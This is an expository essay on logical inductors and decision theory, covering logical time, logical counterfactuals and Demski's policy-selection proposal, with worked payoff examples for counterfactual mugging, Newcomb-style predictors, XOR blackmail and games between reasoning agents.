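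Some of the order is the same in every deductive process for the same axioms. Let φ and ψ be theorems, and suppose ψ comes no later than φ in all of these processes. One of them starts with D_1 = {φ}, so ψ must also be settled at stage 1, which means it must follow from φ by the rules for "and", "or" and "not" alone. Any theorem that follows from φ in this way, such as "φ or χ" for any χ, never comes after φ. But "the digit is even" can come before or after "the digit is 8", even though the first follows from the second by arithmetic.

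Scott Garrabrant's 2018 analogy with relativity helps show what is missing. Garrabrant pictures a reasoner as one point in a network of facts, with arrows from each fact to those that depend on it. Facts with a path leading to the reasoner are in its past, and it can observe them. Facts with a path leading from the reasoner are in its future, and it controls them, whether or not it wants to. The rest are space-like separated from it, the physics term for events that no signal can travel between. Garrabrant argues that probability is meant for these facts, because the usual arguments for it assume that believing something does not affect whether it is true. That assumption fails for a sentence about the reasoner's own probabilities.

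In relativity, observers in relative motion can disagree about which of two spacelike-separated events came first. They all agree on the order of events that a signal could connect, so the order common to every observer is the order of possible causes. Keeping only the common order fails for deductive processes, because the order they all share contains only the relations between "and", "or" and "not". Justifying a richer order requires an argument that some deductive processes are better guides to dependence than others.

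Processes that list short proofs first are the natural candidates, and Garrabrant once conjectured something close to this. He proposed that if "φ implies ψ" has a much shorter proof than "φ implies not ψ", then ψ is what would really follow if φ were true. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* refutes this with an agent that chooses between two actions. Action 2 yields 5, while action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 otherwise. The agent searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that action 1 yields 10, and takes action 1 only if it finds one.

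Peano arithmetic proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0, even though intuitively action 1 would pay 10, since arithmetic is consistent. Suppose the agent takes action 1 and gets something other than 0. Then arithmetic must be consistent, because otherwise the payoff would be 0, and the agent's search must have succeeded, because otherwise it would have taken action 2. From these two facts, Peano arithmetic together with the supposition can prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this kind can do that, so the supposition contradicts Peano arithmetic.

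If the agent's search stops at proofs of length n, this argument is only about log n long. A proof that action 1 yields 10 must be longer than n, because otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1. The short proof gives the wrong counterfactual because it runs backwards, from the action to the successful search that would have caused it. A causal model avoids this by cutting the links between an action and its causes before deriving the action's consequences.

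A second version of the conjecture, in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, measured distances between sentences by proof length, and it failed too. Proof length still seems to carry some information about dependence. *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals* reports that inductors run for a short time often give intuitively correct answers. The paper suggests that this happens when the supposition is closer to its consequences than to the axioms, so the inductor reaches the consequences before it finds the supposition false.

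### Two reasoners

In Demski's picture, predicting something means trying to be logically later than it. Two agents that predict each other are therefore competing to be later. If each predicts by running a copy of the other, neither finishes, because every copy has to run another copy.

Searching for proofs can avoid this regress. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* describes FairBot, a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise. When two FairBots play each other, both find the proof and cooperate. Each decision depends on the other, so neither comes first. A single line of stages can represent simultaneous or sequential decisions, but not this kind of loop. Some loops have no consistent solution. ContrarianBot defects if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates otherwise. Against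 itself, it cannot find a proof that its opponent will cooperate, since the proof would make the opponent defect. It therefore cooperates, so "ContrarianBot cooperates with itself" is true, but ContrarianBot cannot prove it.

MIRI hopes to untangle such loops by separating a rough version of a thing from the detailed version. For two FairBots, an abstract proof of cooperation would come before the actual runs of the programs. Standard causal models handle this poorly. They would draw the arrow from the detailed version to the rough one, because the details determine the rough version, but untangling the loops requires an arrow in the opposite direction.

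Inductors come close to such a separation because an early price approximates a later result. If an agent pays in every one of an endless series of problems but takes 2^n steps to decide the nth, then by provability induction, for large n, an inductor predicting the agent is almost sure by stage n that it pays in problem n. The inductor reaches this prediction long before it could have run the agent. Two inductor-based agents can also predict each other this way, each from how similar agents behaved in similar problems.

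According to Demski, the loop still breaks, because a prediction made without running the computation might be wrong. The late agent always adds a little information. If a well-calibrated predictor gives a decision a probability of 0.99, learning the actual decision provides about 0.08 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin. To remove the remaining uncertainty, the predictor would have to run the agent's whole computation, which would make the predictor the later of the two.

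Having more information can be a disadvantage. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose each driver loses 10 if they crash and gets 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. A driver who predicts that the other will go straight should therefore swerve, losing 1 instead of 10. So an agent that decides at stage 10 to go straight beats one that decides at a much later stage and can predict this choice by rerunning the first ten stages. But if both agents rush to decide first, without predicting each other's choice, both go straight and crash.

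Being later also lets an agent treat a single game as the latest round of many, which explains the title of Demski's post. The agent can examine smaller versions of the game, including the same game between players that have had less time to think. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, it could then play tit-for-tat, cooperating if its opponent cooperated in the smaller versions. This does not guarantee a good result. According to the folk theorems, repeated play can sustain almost any outcome, including one in which both players nearly always defect.

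### "More or less" an equilibrium

The simplest inductor-based agents consider only the decision in front of them and take whichever action has the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. Demski says that such agents "more or less" converge to correlated equilibria with each other. A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over everyone's moves under which no player, on learning only its own assigned move, would gain by switching. A traffic light creates one for two drivers at a crossing. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players choose their moves independently.

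*Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* gives the proof, adapting a 1997 result about players that make calibrated forecasts. The proof requires the inductors to be of similar strength, in the sense that conditioning on a player's own move does not, in the limit, change the probabilities that player assigns to the other players' moves. A commenter asked for a proof that this condition ever holds in a non-trivial case, such as two perfectly symmetrical players. Exact copies that also explore at the same moments violate it, because they always make the same move.

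The condition also fails when one player is much later in logical time. Suppose an inductor-based agent and a far stronger opponent each choose heads or tails. The agent gets 1 if the choices differ, 0.1 if both are heads and 0 if both are tails, while the opponent wants them to match. The opponent can work out which action the agent rates highest and match it, failing only when the agent explores, which it does less and less often. The agent learns that tails almost always earns 0, so it settles for heads and 0.1 per round. If the players' moves were independent, in equilibrium each would choose heads about half the time, and the agent would get about 0.53. Constant heads is not an equilibrium of any kind, because the agent would do better with tails against an opponent sure to choose heads.

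Even players of equal strength can settle into an arbitrary pattern. In a game of chicken repeated once per stage, suppose that inductor A starts with a rich trader that pushes down the expected utility of swerving at even stages, and that B has a similar trader for odd stages. A goes straight at even stages and B learns to swerve then, while at odd stages the roles reverse. The pattern probably continues after the traders run out of money, because a player that explores by going straight when the other does crashes and learns to avoid going straight at those stages. With the payoffs above, each player averages 0, slightly better than the −0.1 of the Nash equilibrium in which both choose at random. The alternation is a correlated equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium of the single game.

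### Clocks that disagree

The stages in these examples are numbered as if both players shared one clock. A commenter on Demski's post objected that agents need not share a notion of logical time, and may have no incentive to adopt one. In the commenter's version of the hitchhiker problem, the driver has just caught the traveller lying. Repeating the promise is useless, because the traveller is still the person who lied a moment ago. The traveller has to show that some logical time has passed, that they have learned from the failed attempt, and that thinking in the car will not take them to a later point at which they decide not to pay. If both parties knew they used the same logical time, this would be like proving that one remembers a shared past event.

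Two inductors may not share a clock, because their deductive processes can prove the same theorems in different orders. Suppose that A's deductive process proves φ at stage 40 and ψ at stage 9,000, while B's proves ψ at stage 40 and φ at stage 9,000. Almost 9,000 of A's stages fit the instruction "use your beliefs from after φ was proved but before ψ was", but none of B's do.

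## Evaluating a counterfactual from an earlier stage

Two inductors can settle the same two theorems in different orders, but an agent that consults only its own inductor has a single order. Under the earlier-stage rule, the agent evaluates a counterfactual about a mathematical fact using the beliefs P_m from some stage m before its inductor settled the fact. In the direct form of the rule, the agent supposes that a false sentence is true and uses the conditional probabilities from stage m. In the policy form, the agent uses P_m to choose a policy, which it follows later.

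### Supposing the false sentence

Let φ be a sentence that the agent has since refuted, and let ψ be a possible consequence of it. The direct form takes the ratio

P_m(ψ | φ) = P_m(ψ and φ) / P_m(φ)

at a stage m where φ still had a substantial price. For example, take two programs that compute digits of π by different formulas. Let φ be "the first program returns an odd 10,000th digit" and let ψ be the same claim about the second program. Suppose that at stage 300 the inductor prices φ at 0.50 and prices "the programs disagree about this digit" at 0.02. If the prices are roughly coherent, "ψ and φ" costs at least 0.48, so P_m(ψ | φ) is at least 0.48/0.50 = 0.96. According to stage 300, if one method had given an odd digit, the other would almost certainly have done so too.

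By stage 9,000 the price of φ is only 0.01, so the price of "ψ and φ" can be anything from 0 to 0.01, and the ratio of the second price to the first can be anything from 0 to 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues discuss such questions in their list of open problems, using Fermat's Last Theorem as the example. If someone had asked a mathematician in 1993 what would follow if the theorem were false, the mathematician would have mentioned elliptic curves that lack a property called modularity. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, logic allows any answer, including that 1 = 2. The 1993 answer seems better, and Garrabrant and colleagues see intuitive reasons to expect answers like it from a logical inductor. The inductor's beliefs have to allow for worlds in which the theorem is false until the deductive process rules them out, and if the proof takes a long time to arrive, its beliefs about those worlds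 are probably reasonable. But they have not proved this. The claim that the theorem is false has probability 0 in the limit, so the guarantees about limits don't constrain probabilities conditional on it.

Even perfect answers to such questions would not make an agent pay in counterfactual mugging with a logical coin. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* supposes that we had a fully trustworthy account of logical counterfactuals, and considers an agent that has already seen that the digit is even. If this agent asks what would happen if it paid, the right answer is that it would lose its money and the digit would still be even.

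The post's remedy is to judge strategies by their average results. The agent works through a series of problems with successive digits of π and uses whichever strategy on a finite list would have earned the most per problem so far. It switches only when another strategy is ahead by more than a fixed margin. The post proves that the agent's average ends up within that margin of the best strategy's, provided that the averages converge and early mistakes eventually stop mattering. If paying loses 10 dollars on even digits and gains 100 on odd ones, it averages 45 dollars per problem. However, if the series includes only even digits, paying averages −10 dollars, although the agent faces the same offer each time. Whether the agent should pay therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of series.

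### Choosing a policy early

The policy form avoids that choice. It grew out of *Predictable Exploration*, a post about agents that explore. Such agents occasionally take an action for reasons unrelated to its expected value, so that they can learn from the result. An agent that explores unpredictably learns what happens when nobody expects its action. If a predictor is involved, the agent also needs to learn what happens when others can predict its behaviour. The post suggests exploring among policies and using an early stage to decide when to explore, so that anyone who runs an inductor for longer can predict the exploration.

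*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* turns this into a full procedure. To act in problem n, the agent takes four steps:

1. It calculates m = f(n), where f is a slow-growing function such as log n, and runs the inductor to stage m.
2. For each policy p on a finite list L_n, it uses P_m to estimate the expected utility of following p.
3. It chooses the policy with the highest estimate, except in rare exploration rounds, when it picks one from the list at random.
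4. It runs the inductor on to stage n, gives P_n to the chosen policy as input, and takes the action that the policy returns.

In symbols, the best policy is the p in L_n that maximises

E_m[ U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p ],

where E_m is the expected value according to P_m and U(x) is the utility in problem x. Outside exploration rounds, the action is A(n) = best_n(P_n).

The formula has x instead of n because n may be so large that no trader at stage m trades sentences that mention it. For example, if f(n) is the base-2 logarithm rounded down, m is 20 for every n from 1,048,576 to 2,097,151. At stage 20 the agent chooses a policy for some unspecified problem in that range, and the policy can take the details of the actual problem from P_n.

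The list of policies has to grow with n so that it eventually includes the best one, but slowly enough that traders have time to correct inflated estimates. If most of the estimates are poor, the policy with the highest estimate will usually be one whose value P_m overestimates. Suppose the highest-rated policies turn out, on average, δ worse than estimated. A trader can then profit by betting against every policy whose estimate is within some ε < δ of the top, which lowers the inflated estimates. Demski thinks a suitable growth rate very probably exists, but did not work it out.

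The agent never has to assume something it has refuted. At stage n it may be certain that the digit is even. It passes that belief to the policy along with the rest of P_n, and takes the action the policy returns. It makes all its suppositions earlier, at stage m, and they are about which policy it follows. That question is still open then, because the answer depends on P_m and on exploration rounds that traders at stage m cannot predict. Each policy on the list therefore has a positive probability, so the conditional expectations are defined.

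Paul Christiano commented that policy selection looked very close to UDT 2, an earlier proposal in which an updateless agent decides how long to think and then chooses a program to run. Demski replied that policy selection has a precise definition, which UDT 2 lacks, and that it is only "mostly updateless", to a degree that f controls.

### Paying for a logical coin

Let q be the early price of "the 10,000th digit is odd". The policy of paying Omega when asked then has an expected value of

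100q − 10(1 − q) = 110q − 10 dollars,

and refusing is worth 0. At q = 0.5, paying is worth 45 dollars, as with the fair coin. Once the agent knows that the digit is even, q is 0 and paying is worth −10. Paying is the better policy whenever q is above 1/11, or about 0.09.

The table applies this to the invented history of E, the sentence "the digit is even", with q equal to 1 minus the price of E.

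| Stage m used to choose | P_m(E) | Value of paying, in dollars | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.50 | 45.00 | Pay |
| 2,000 | 0.56 | 38.40 | Pay |
| 3,000 | 0.47 | 48.30 | Pay |
| 6,000 | 0.98 | −7.80 | Refuse |
| 9,000 | 0.99 | −8.90 | Refuse |

The early stage must come before the prices reveal the digit's parity. Coming before the proof of E is not enough, since stage 6,000 already leads to a refusal although the proof has not arrived. A stage can also be too early. At stage 5, "even" and "odd" both have the default price of 0, so every policy looks worthless.

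*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* states that the agent converges to paying if the digit is too hard for traders at stage f(n) to compute. Demski supports this with the payoff calculation but does not give a full proof, which would also have to show that P_m has learned how Omega behaves.

Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could commit itself to ignoring what it learns about the coin. Demski answered that this works as a special case, but that information does not always divide neatly into kinds to ignore and kinds to use. If Omega also offers a side bet on the digit's parity at even odds, a good policy is to pay when asked and to bet on whichever parity P_n favours. The agent then ignores what it has learned about the digit when deciding whether to pay, but uses it when betting.

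*UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* argues that an agent should use its early beliefs because it should never have reason to wish it were less intelligent. An agent that decides by its latest beliefs does worse in these problems with every digit it learns. A commenter replied that the difficulty of the calculation is irrelevant, and that the agent should ask whether Omega made its commitment before calculating the digit and whether Omega really would have paid.

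*Doubts about Updatelessness* presents a more serious challenge, in which an agent does better by knowing the digit before it chooses its policy. With the argument adapted to the stakes used here, the informed agent chooses to refuse if the digit is even, and gets 0. If the digit is odd, it chooses to pay when asked and collects 100 dollars, and it never has to pay because Omega never asks. Over many digits it averages 50 dollars, compared with 45 for an agent that chooses without knowing the digit.

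This works only if Omega examines the policy that the agent actually chose. If Omega instead works out which policy the agent would have chosen had it believed from the start that the digit was even, Omega will always predict a refusal, and the informed agent will never receive anything.

The same post shows that an agent should first learn everything that the predictor holds fixed. Suppose Omega pays 2 dollars if a bit is 1, provided that the agent would have paid 1 dollar if it were 0. A second bit, which the agent may look at beforehand, matches the first 75% of the time. An agent that doesn't look should choose to pay, for an average of ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = 0.50 dollars. An agent that looks can choose to pay only if the second bit is 1. It then averages 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = 1.25 dollars when the second bit is 1 and gets 0 otherwise, for an overall average of about 0.63. Looking helps because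 Omega holds the second bit fixed when it considers what the agent would have done. If Omega changed both bits together, the agent should choose before looking. The post proves a general version of this for ordinary probabilities, but the proof does not quite work for logical inductors.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take one or both of two boxes. The first visibly holds 1,000 dollars. The second holds 1,000,000 dollars if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. In the variant called Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has enough computing power to work out what the predictor did. It then treats the contents as given and takes both boxes, since that always yields 1,000 dollars more. The predictor can foresee this by simple reasoning, so it leaves the second box empty. Because of its extra computing power, the agent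 ends up with 1,000 dollars instead of 1,000,000.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* proves that this happens to a proof-searching agent in a model due to Vladimir Slepnev. The agent searches Peano arithmetic for a proof that some action yields 1,001,000 dollars, then 1,000,000, then 1,000, then 0, and takes the action in the first proof it finds. The predictor uses the stronger axioms of ZFC set theory but examines only proofs up to a fixed length. If the predictor fills the box, the agent can prove this by running the predictor's whole computation, so it proves that taking both boxes yields 1,001,000 dollars and takes both. If the predictor leaves the box empty, the agent proves that taking both yields 1,000 dollars and again takes both. The predictor finds a short proof that the agent takes both boxes in either case, so it leaves the box empty.

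The post also proves that if the agent has the stronger axioms and the predictor the weaker ones, the agent takes one box and gets the million. One commenter noted that in the failing case, the agent cannot prove from its axioms that the predictor's are consistent, so taking both boxes is arguably right.

In the version for inductors, the agent runs to stage n and the predictor only to an earlier stage g(n). For the policy form to work, f(n) must be much smaller than g(n). For example, the agent might choose its policy at stage 20, while the predictor runs to stage 1,000 and the agent acts at stage 1,048,576. The problem then unfolds like this:

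1. At stage 20 the agent does not know what is in the second box. It has learned from similar problems that the predictor's guesses match the policies that agents choose. It estimates about 1,000,000 dollars for taking one box and about 1,000 for taking both, and chooses to take one.
2. By stage 1,000 the predictor can repeat the calculation that selected the policy. It becomes nearly certain that the agent will take one box, so it fills the second box.
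3. By stage 1,048,576 the agent knows that the second box is full. It follows its policy anyway and leaves the 1,000 dollars behind.

The agent must choose its policy at a stage too early for it to have worked out the predictor's guess. An agent that chose after stage 1,000 could already have worked out the guess, and would then treat the contents of the box as independent of its policy.

The agent can also choose a policy that exploits the predictor's rule. Suppose the predictor fills the box whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%. The agent can then take both boxes just under 5% of the time, which adds almost 50 dollars to its average of 1,000,000. If the predictor instead puts in 1,000,000r dollars, where r is the probability that the agent takes one box, the agent expects 1,000,000r + 1,000(1 − r) dollars, which is highest at r = 1. Demski sketches all this without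 proving it.

A comment on *Predictable Exploration* explains why agents that search for proofs cannot easily copy this method. A search that stopped early could establish that one-boxing would have a short proof, which the predictor would find. But the agent would have to stop early enough for the predictor to prove what the agent does, and late enough for the agent to see that the predictor is reliable. Limits on what a reasoner can prove about its own proofs make it very unlikely that such a moment exists. An inductor needs only confidence, not proof, and it can come to trust a stronger reasoner from experience. The commenter thinks such a moment quite probably exists for an inductor, but gives no proof.

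### Existing, and receiving a letter

An agent can also know too much about its own circumstances. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, someone builds an agent to plant flowers but gives it a utility function that places no particular value on flowers. The builder examines the code and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant them. Suppose existing is worth 10 to the agent and planting costs 3. An agent that knows it exists compares 10 for not planting with 7 for planting, and doesn't plant. At an early stage, before it knows whether the builder ran it, it compares 7 for a policy of planting with 0 for never existing, so it chooses to plant.

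At the early stage, the agent must not yet know that it exists, and a slow-growing f may not ensure this. If the deductive process supplies axioms about the agent or its sensor readings, the agent may be able to infer its existence from the start. Demski's sketch applies only if the utility function also covers worlds where the builder never runs the agent.

In XOR blackmail, the early stage must not yet have the information that a letter has arrived. Suppose a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost 10,000 dollars to remove. An accurate predictor sends the owner a letter if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the owner will respond to the letter by sending 100 dollars. The letter explains this rule.

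An owner who has the letter can reason that if they pay, there are no termites and they lose 100 dollars, whereas if they refuse, there are termites and they lose 10,000. Paying looks much better. But it does nothing to the termites, and only changes when the letter comes. If the owner's policy is to pay, the letter comes in the 99% of cases without termites, and the expected result is

−(0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 10,000) = −199 dollars.

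If the policy is to refuse, the letter comes only when there are termites, and the expected result is −0.01 × 10,000 = −100 dollars. An agent that chooses its policy before it knows about the letter will choose to refuse.

An inductor can know that a letter has come only if the letter enters its deductive process. Demski therefore has the predictor simulate a copy of the agent that always receives the letter, and use the copy's response to decide whether to send the letter to the real agent. The copy's response doesn't affect the chance of disaster, so Demski concludes that policy selection converges to refusing. This argument is also a sketch.

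### A bit only the agent knows

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, describes a problem in which an agent suffers from knowing a secret. The agent chooses 5 or 10. It also knows a random bit b, which a much stronger predictor does not know and considers equally likely to be 0 or 1. If b is 1, the agent receives a large bonus for being predicted to choose 5 in the case where b is 0. Its utility is

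U = (A + b × 100 × Q(A = 5 | b = 0)) / 1000,

where A is its choice and Q is the probability that the predictor assigns. Leaving out the division by 1000, and assuming the predictor is right, the four possible policies pay as follows.

| Choice if b = 0 | Choice if b = 1 | Payoff if b = 0 | Payoff if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
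| 5 | 10 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |

An agent that decides after learning b ends up with the first policy. If b is 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done if b were 0, so it takes the 10. If b is 0, there is no bonus to earn, so it again takes the 10. Garrabrant argues that an inductor-based agent converges to this behaviour, averaging 10 when it could have averaged 57.5. An agent that foresaw this before learning b would want to commit even to choosing 5 every time.

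Garrabrant thinks such situations are common. People who have no secret to keep sometimes refuse to answer questions, even though refusing does them some social harm, so that a refusal reveals nothing when they do have a secret. Poker players face the same problem when they decide how to play weak hands.

An ordinary updateless agent solves the problem by going back to its prior, where b is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and choosing the last policy in the table. In April 2017 Garrabrant wrote that nobody knew how to do this under logical uncertainty, because an inductor does not form its beliefs by updating a prior that it could return to.

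An earlier attempt used universal inductors, which receive no theorems. To make one reason about arithmetic, we condition its probabilities on the theorems of arithmetic, so its probabilities before conditioning look like a natural prior. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains that an agent using this prior is updateless about which theory is true, but not about the results of computations. The inductor's traders do their own calculations. According to *Doubts about Updatelessness*, a universal inductor that has run for long enough and seen enough opening digits of a mathematical constant is nearly sure of the distant digits too. Removing the theorems leaves this knowledge in place, whereas going back to an earlier stage also removes the traders' calculations.

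The policy form seems to fit the hidden-bit problem well. It needs an early stage at which b is still unsettled, and Garrabrant's setup ensures this. The bits are sentences that the axioms do not decide, and the agent's deductive process reveals the nth bit only at stage n. No trader can determine it sooner, so its price at stage f(n) should be near 0.5. If P_m also forecasts the predictor's response correctly, the agent chooses the policy worth 57.5. Demski's post on policy selection does not discuss this problem, so the solution is an extrapolation from the post's other sketches and has no proof.

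### When both players choose early

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski conjectures that "a plausible outcome" in the Prisoner's Dilemma is for the agent to choose NicerBot, a policy that cooperates with slightly higher probability than P_n assigns to the opponent's cooperation. The opponent's policy must still be unknown at the early stage, or the agent could not expect its own choice to influence that policy.

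The payoffs given earlier show why NicerBot encourages cooperation. An opponent that cooperates with probability p against a player that cooperates with probability r has an expected payoff of 1 + 2r − p. If r is fixed, the opponent does best with p = 0. But a NicerBot that predicts the opponent correctly cooperates with probability r = p + ε, where ε is its added margin. The opponent's payoff is then 1 + p + 2ε, which increases with p until r reaches 1. Two NicerBots raise each other's probability of cooperating until both always cooperate. Without the margin, they could stay at any shared probability, including zero.

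Two NicerBots are still not in equilibrium, because the best reply to NicerBot is to cooperate with probability 1 − ε, which earns 2 + ε instead of 2. Demski thinks the players might hover near full cooperation anyway.

*Predictable Exploration* points out further difficulties. Simple inductor-based agents would defect against NicerBot. A more sophisticated opponent might also defect at first to teach the agent that it must adopt a more generous policy. Players that use different functions f might behave differently again.

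Demski later became more pessimistic. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) points to a problem in the game of chicken. Each player wants to commit first, which means deciding before seeing what the other does, but each also wants to understand how the other would respond. The post calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Agents usually reach an equilibrium by learning from past play, but an agent that chooses at a very early stage has little to learn from. This difficulty does not arise in the other problems, because the predictor responds to a policy that the agent has already chosen.

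### No single correct view

Many proposals in decision theory try to find the one correct account of what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski is suspicious of this project because the word "counterfactual" is so loose that a theorist can build into it whatever the agent ought to think and hope that someone later finds a formal definition to match.

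Demski's alternative uses only ordinary conditional probabilities. The agent can recover much of an outsider's view of the problem by going back to a stage where it did not yet know what it would do. Each stage gives a different version of the problem, as seen with a different amount of computing power. None of these versions is uniquely correct, though some have most of the properties that people want from counterfactuals. In the invented history of E, paying Omega is worth $45 when evaluated from stage 300 and −$7.80 from stage 6,000, and on Demski's view neither figure is the true value.

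Demski also calls policy selection "a dirty trick" that provides no insight. It solves the five-and-ten problem too, but fails on Troll Bridge, a problem in which a troll punishes exploration. Its successes depend on a well-chosen f.

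## Choosing which stage to use

An agent that follows the earlier-stage rule has to pick a stage, and its decision can depend on that choice alone. Let E be the sentence "the 10,000th digit is even", and let P be its price at an early stage, which is the probability that stage gives to the losing parity. With stakes of 10 and 100 dollars, the agent should pay Omega only if P is below 10/11, or about 0.909. In the invented history, P rises past this threshold between stages 3,000 and 6,000, so the decision changes from paying to refusing before E is proved.

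The threshold depends on the stakes, and is b/(a + b) when Omega asks for a dollars and offers b. In *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, Omega asks for 100 dollars and offers 10,000, so the threshold is 100/101, or about 0.9901. At stage 6,000 the price is 0.98 and paying is worth 0.02 × 10,000 − 0.98 × 100 = 102 dollars, so the agent pays where it refused at the smaller stakes. At stage 9,000 the price is 0.99 and paying is still worth 1 dollar, though the deductive process already contains the proof. Neither the proof cutoff nor a price cutoff with a fixed margin marks the point where the agent switches from paying to refusing.

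### Early prices can be anything

The definition of a logical inductor does not favour any particular stage. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets have the same prices at all but finitely many stages, then either both are logical inductors or neither is (Theorem 4.6.1, closure under finite perturbations). In their example, a market is still a logical inductor after someone sets every price on day 23 to 0.

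This follows from the definition of exploitation, which requires gains without limit. Suppose a trader could exploit the altered market. A second trader could make no trades at the altered stages and then place the first trader's orders in the original market, using a stored copy of the altered prices to compute them. The two traders' holdings would differ only by what the first one traded at the finitely many altered stages. Their net worths would therefore differ by a bounded amount, so the second trader would exploit the original market.

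For the agent facing Omega, this means that one logical inductor prices E at 0.50 at stage 300 and another, otherwise identical, prices it at 0.95. An agent that consults stage 300 pays in the first case and refuses in the second. Likewise, for any finite list of decisions and any verdicts we want on them, some logical inductor gives those verdicts.

Garrabrant and colleagues leave open the order in which their algorithm lists the traders, so choosing that algorithm does not settle which stage to use. Trader k starts trading at stage k, with a weight proportional to 2^(−k). Moving a trader from 40th place to first multiplies its weight by 2^39, or about 550 billion, and lets it trade from the first stage. Early prices depend heavily on this ordering, much as a Bayesian's early opinions depend on the prior.

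### What happens in the long run

An agent that uses policy selection consults stage f(n) in problem n. If f grows without limit, the agent eventually stops using any ruined stage, but it may use that stage in many problems first. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n rounded down, the agent uses stage 23 for every problem from 8,388,608 to 16,777,215, so ruining that one stage can spoil more than eight million decisions.

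Beyond the ruined stages, the theorem on pseudorandom frequencies implies that the early price of the losing side approaches 0.5 if traders at the consulted stages cannot predict the coins and half of the coins come up each way. The price is therefore below 10/11 in all but finitely many problems. But the theorem does not bound the number of exceptions, so an agent facing Omega today cannot use it to determine whether today's problem is one of them.

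The coins also have to get harder as n increases. Suppose Omega uses the 10,000th digit in every problem. With the logarithmic f, the agent consults stage 6,000 or later from problem 2^6000 onwards, and with the smaller stakes it refuses from then on. Any other f that grows without limit also eventually leads to refusal, because the price of E approaches 1. An f that stops at stage 300 avoids this, but then the agent relies on that stage forever, and its prices could be anything because logical inductors are closed under finite perturbations.

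### Slower and faster choices of f

A slower f makes more coins count as hard. The table compares three functions, assuming traders can take a number of steps polynomial in the stage number. The known methods for finding the nth digit of π take at least about n steps, while testing whether n is prime takes a number of steps polynomial in the number of digits of n. The last column gives the first problem in which the agent consults stage 300, the earliest stage in the invented history with a sensible price for E.

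| f(n) | Can traders find the nth digit of π? | Can traders test whether n is prime? | First problem that uses stage 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √n | Yes | Yes | 90,000 |
| log₂ n | No | Yes | 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90 |
| log₂ log₂ n | No | No | 2^(2^300) |

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* assumes traders with exponential time, so f must grow more slowly. At stage log₂ n, these traders can take about n steps or more, which is enough to find the nth digit. The agent therefore needs something like the function in the last row to be ignorant of that digit.

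Demski regards the trade-off as real, not as a defect of the method. To pay Omega when the coin is easy to compute, an agent has to "accept crazier possibilities". Suppose the coin's result depends on whether 91 is prime. An agent that pays must choose its policy at a stage whose probabilities don't yet reflect that 91 is 7 × 13, and those probabilities may be just as unreliable about Omega, money and the agent's own program. Demski complains that policy selection gives no guidance on which f to use.

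Using the earliest stage does not work either. Stuart Armstrong suggested that the agent look for problems like counterfactual mugging at the very beginning and immediately decide what to do about them. Demski answered that the inductor's first beliefs are too poor to detect such problems.

### Two facts in the wrong order

A single stage may also be too early for one fact and too late for another. Suppose Omega has published its program, and let R be the sentence "the program pays the reward". Most such programs have turned out to be faulty, so the inductor initially prices R at 0.05. By stage 6,000 it has computed the parity of the digit, and by stage 7,000 it has established that R is true. If r is the price of R and the two facts are independent, the policy of paying is worth 100r(1 − P) − 10P dollars.

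| Beliefs used | Price of "even" | Price of R | Value of paying, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 300 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.50 |
| Stage 6,500 | 0.98 | 0.05 | −9.70 |
| Stage 8,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 | −7.82 |
| Ignorant of the digit, informed about R | 0.50 | 0.99 | 44.50 |

All three stages favour refusing. The beliefs in the last row, which favour paying, do not occur at any stage, though they would have if the inductor had learned R first. With more facts, a convenient order becomes less likely. If an agent wants to know five facts and ignore five others, and all ten arrive in random order, the five it wants come first in only 1 case out of 252.

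Policy selection can avoid the difficulty here. At stage 300 the agent can choose the policy "pay if P_n assigns high probability to R", which is worth about 0.05 × 45 = 2.25 dollars, so it is better than refusing. The policy uses the later stage's information about R and ignores its information about the digit.

This fails when the second fact affects what the policy is worth. Suppose a long calculation determines whether the agent faces Omega or No-mega, who gives 100 dollars to agents that would have refused Omega. If stage 300 considers the two equally likely, paying is worth 22.50 dollars and refusing is worth 50, so the agent refuses. It cannot leave the question of which one it faces to P_n, because No-mega's reward depends on what the agent would do after learning that it faces Omega. If the agent faces Omega, someone who knew that but not the digit would have chosen to pay.

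### Can a still earlier stage choose?

Demski ends *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* by asking whether there is a principled way to avoid both the chaos of a market that is too young and knowledge the agent should not act on. Demski would be surprised if there were, but would also be surprised if nothing formal could be said about which stage is best.

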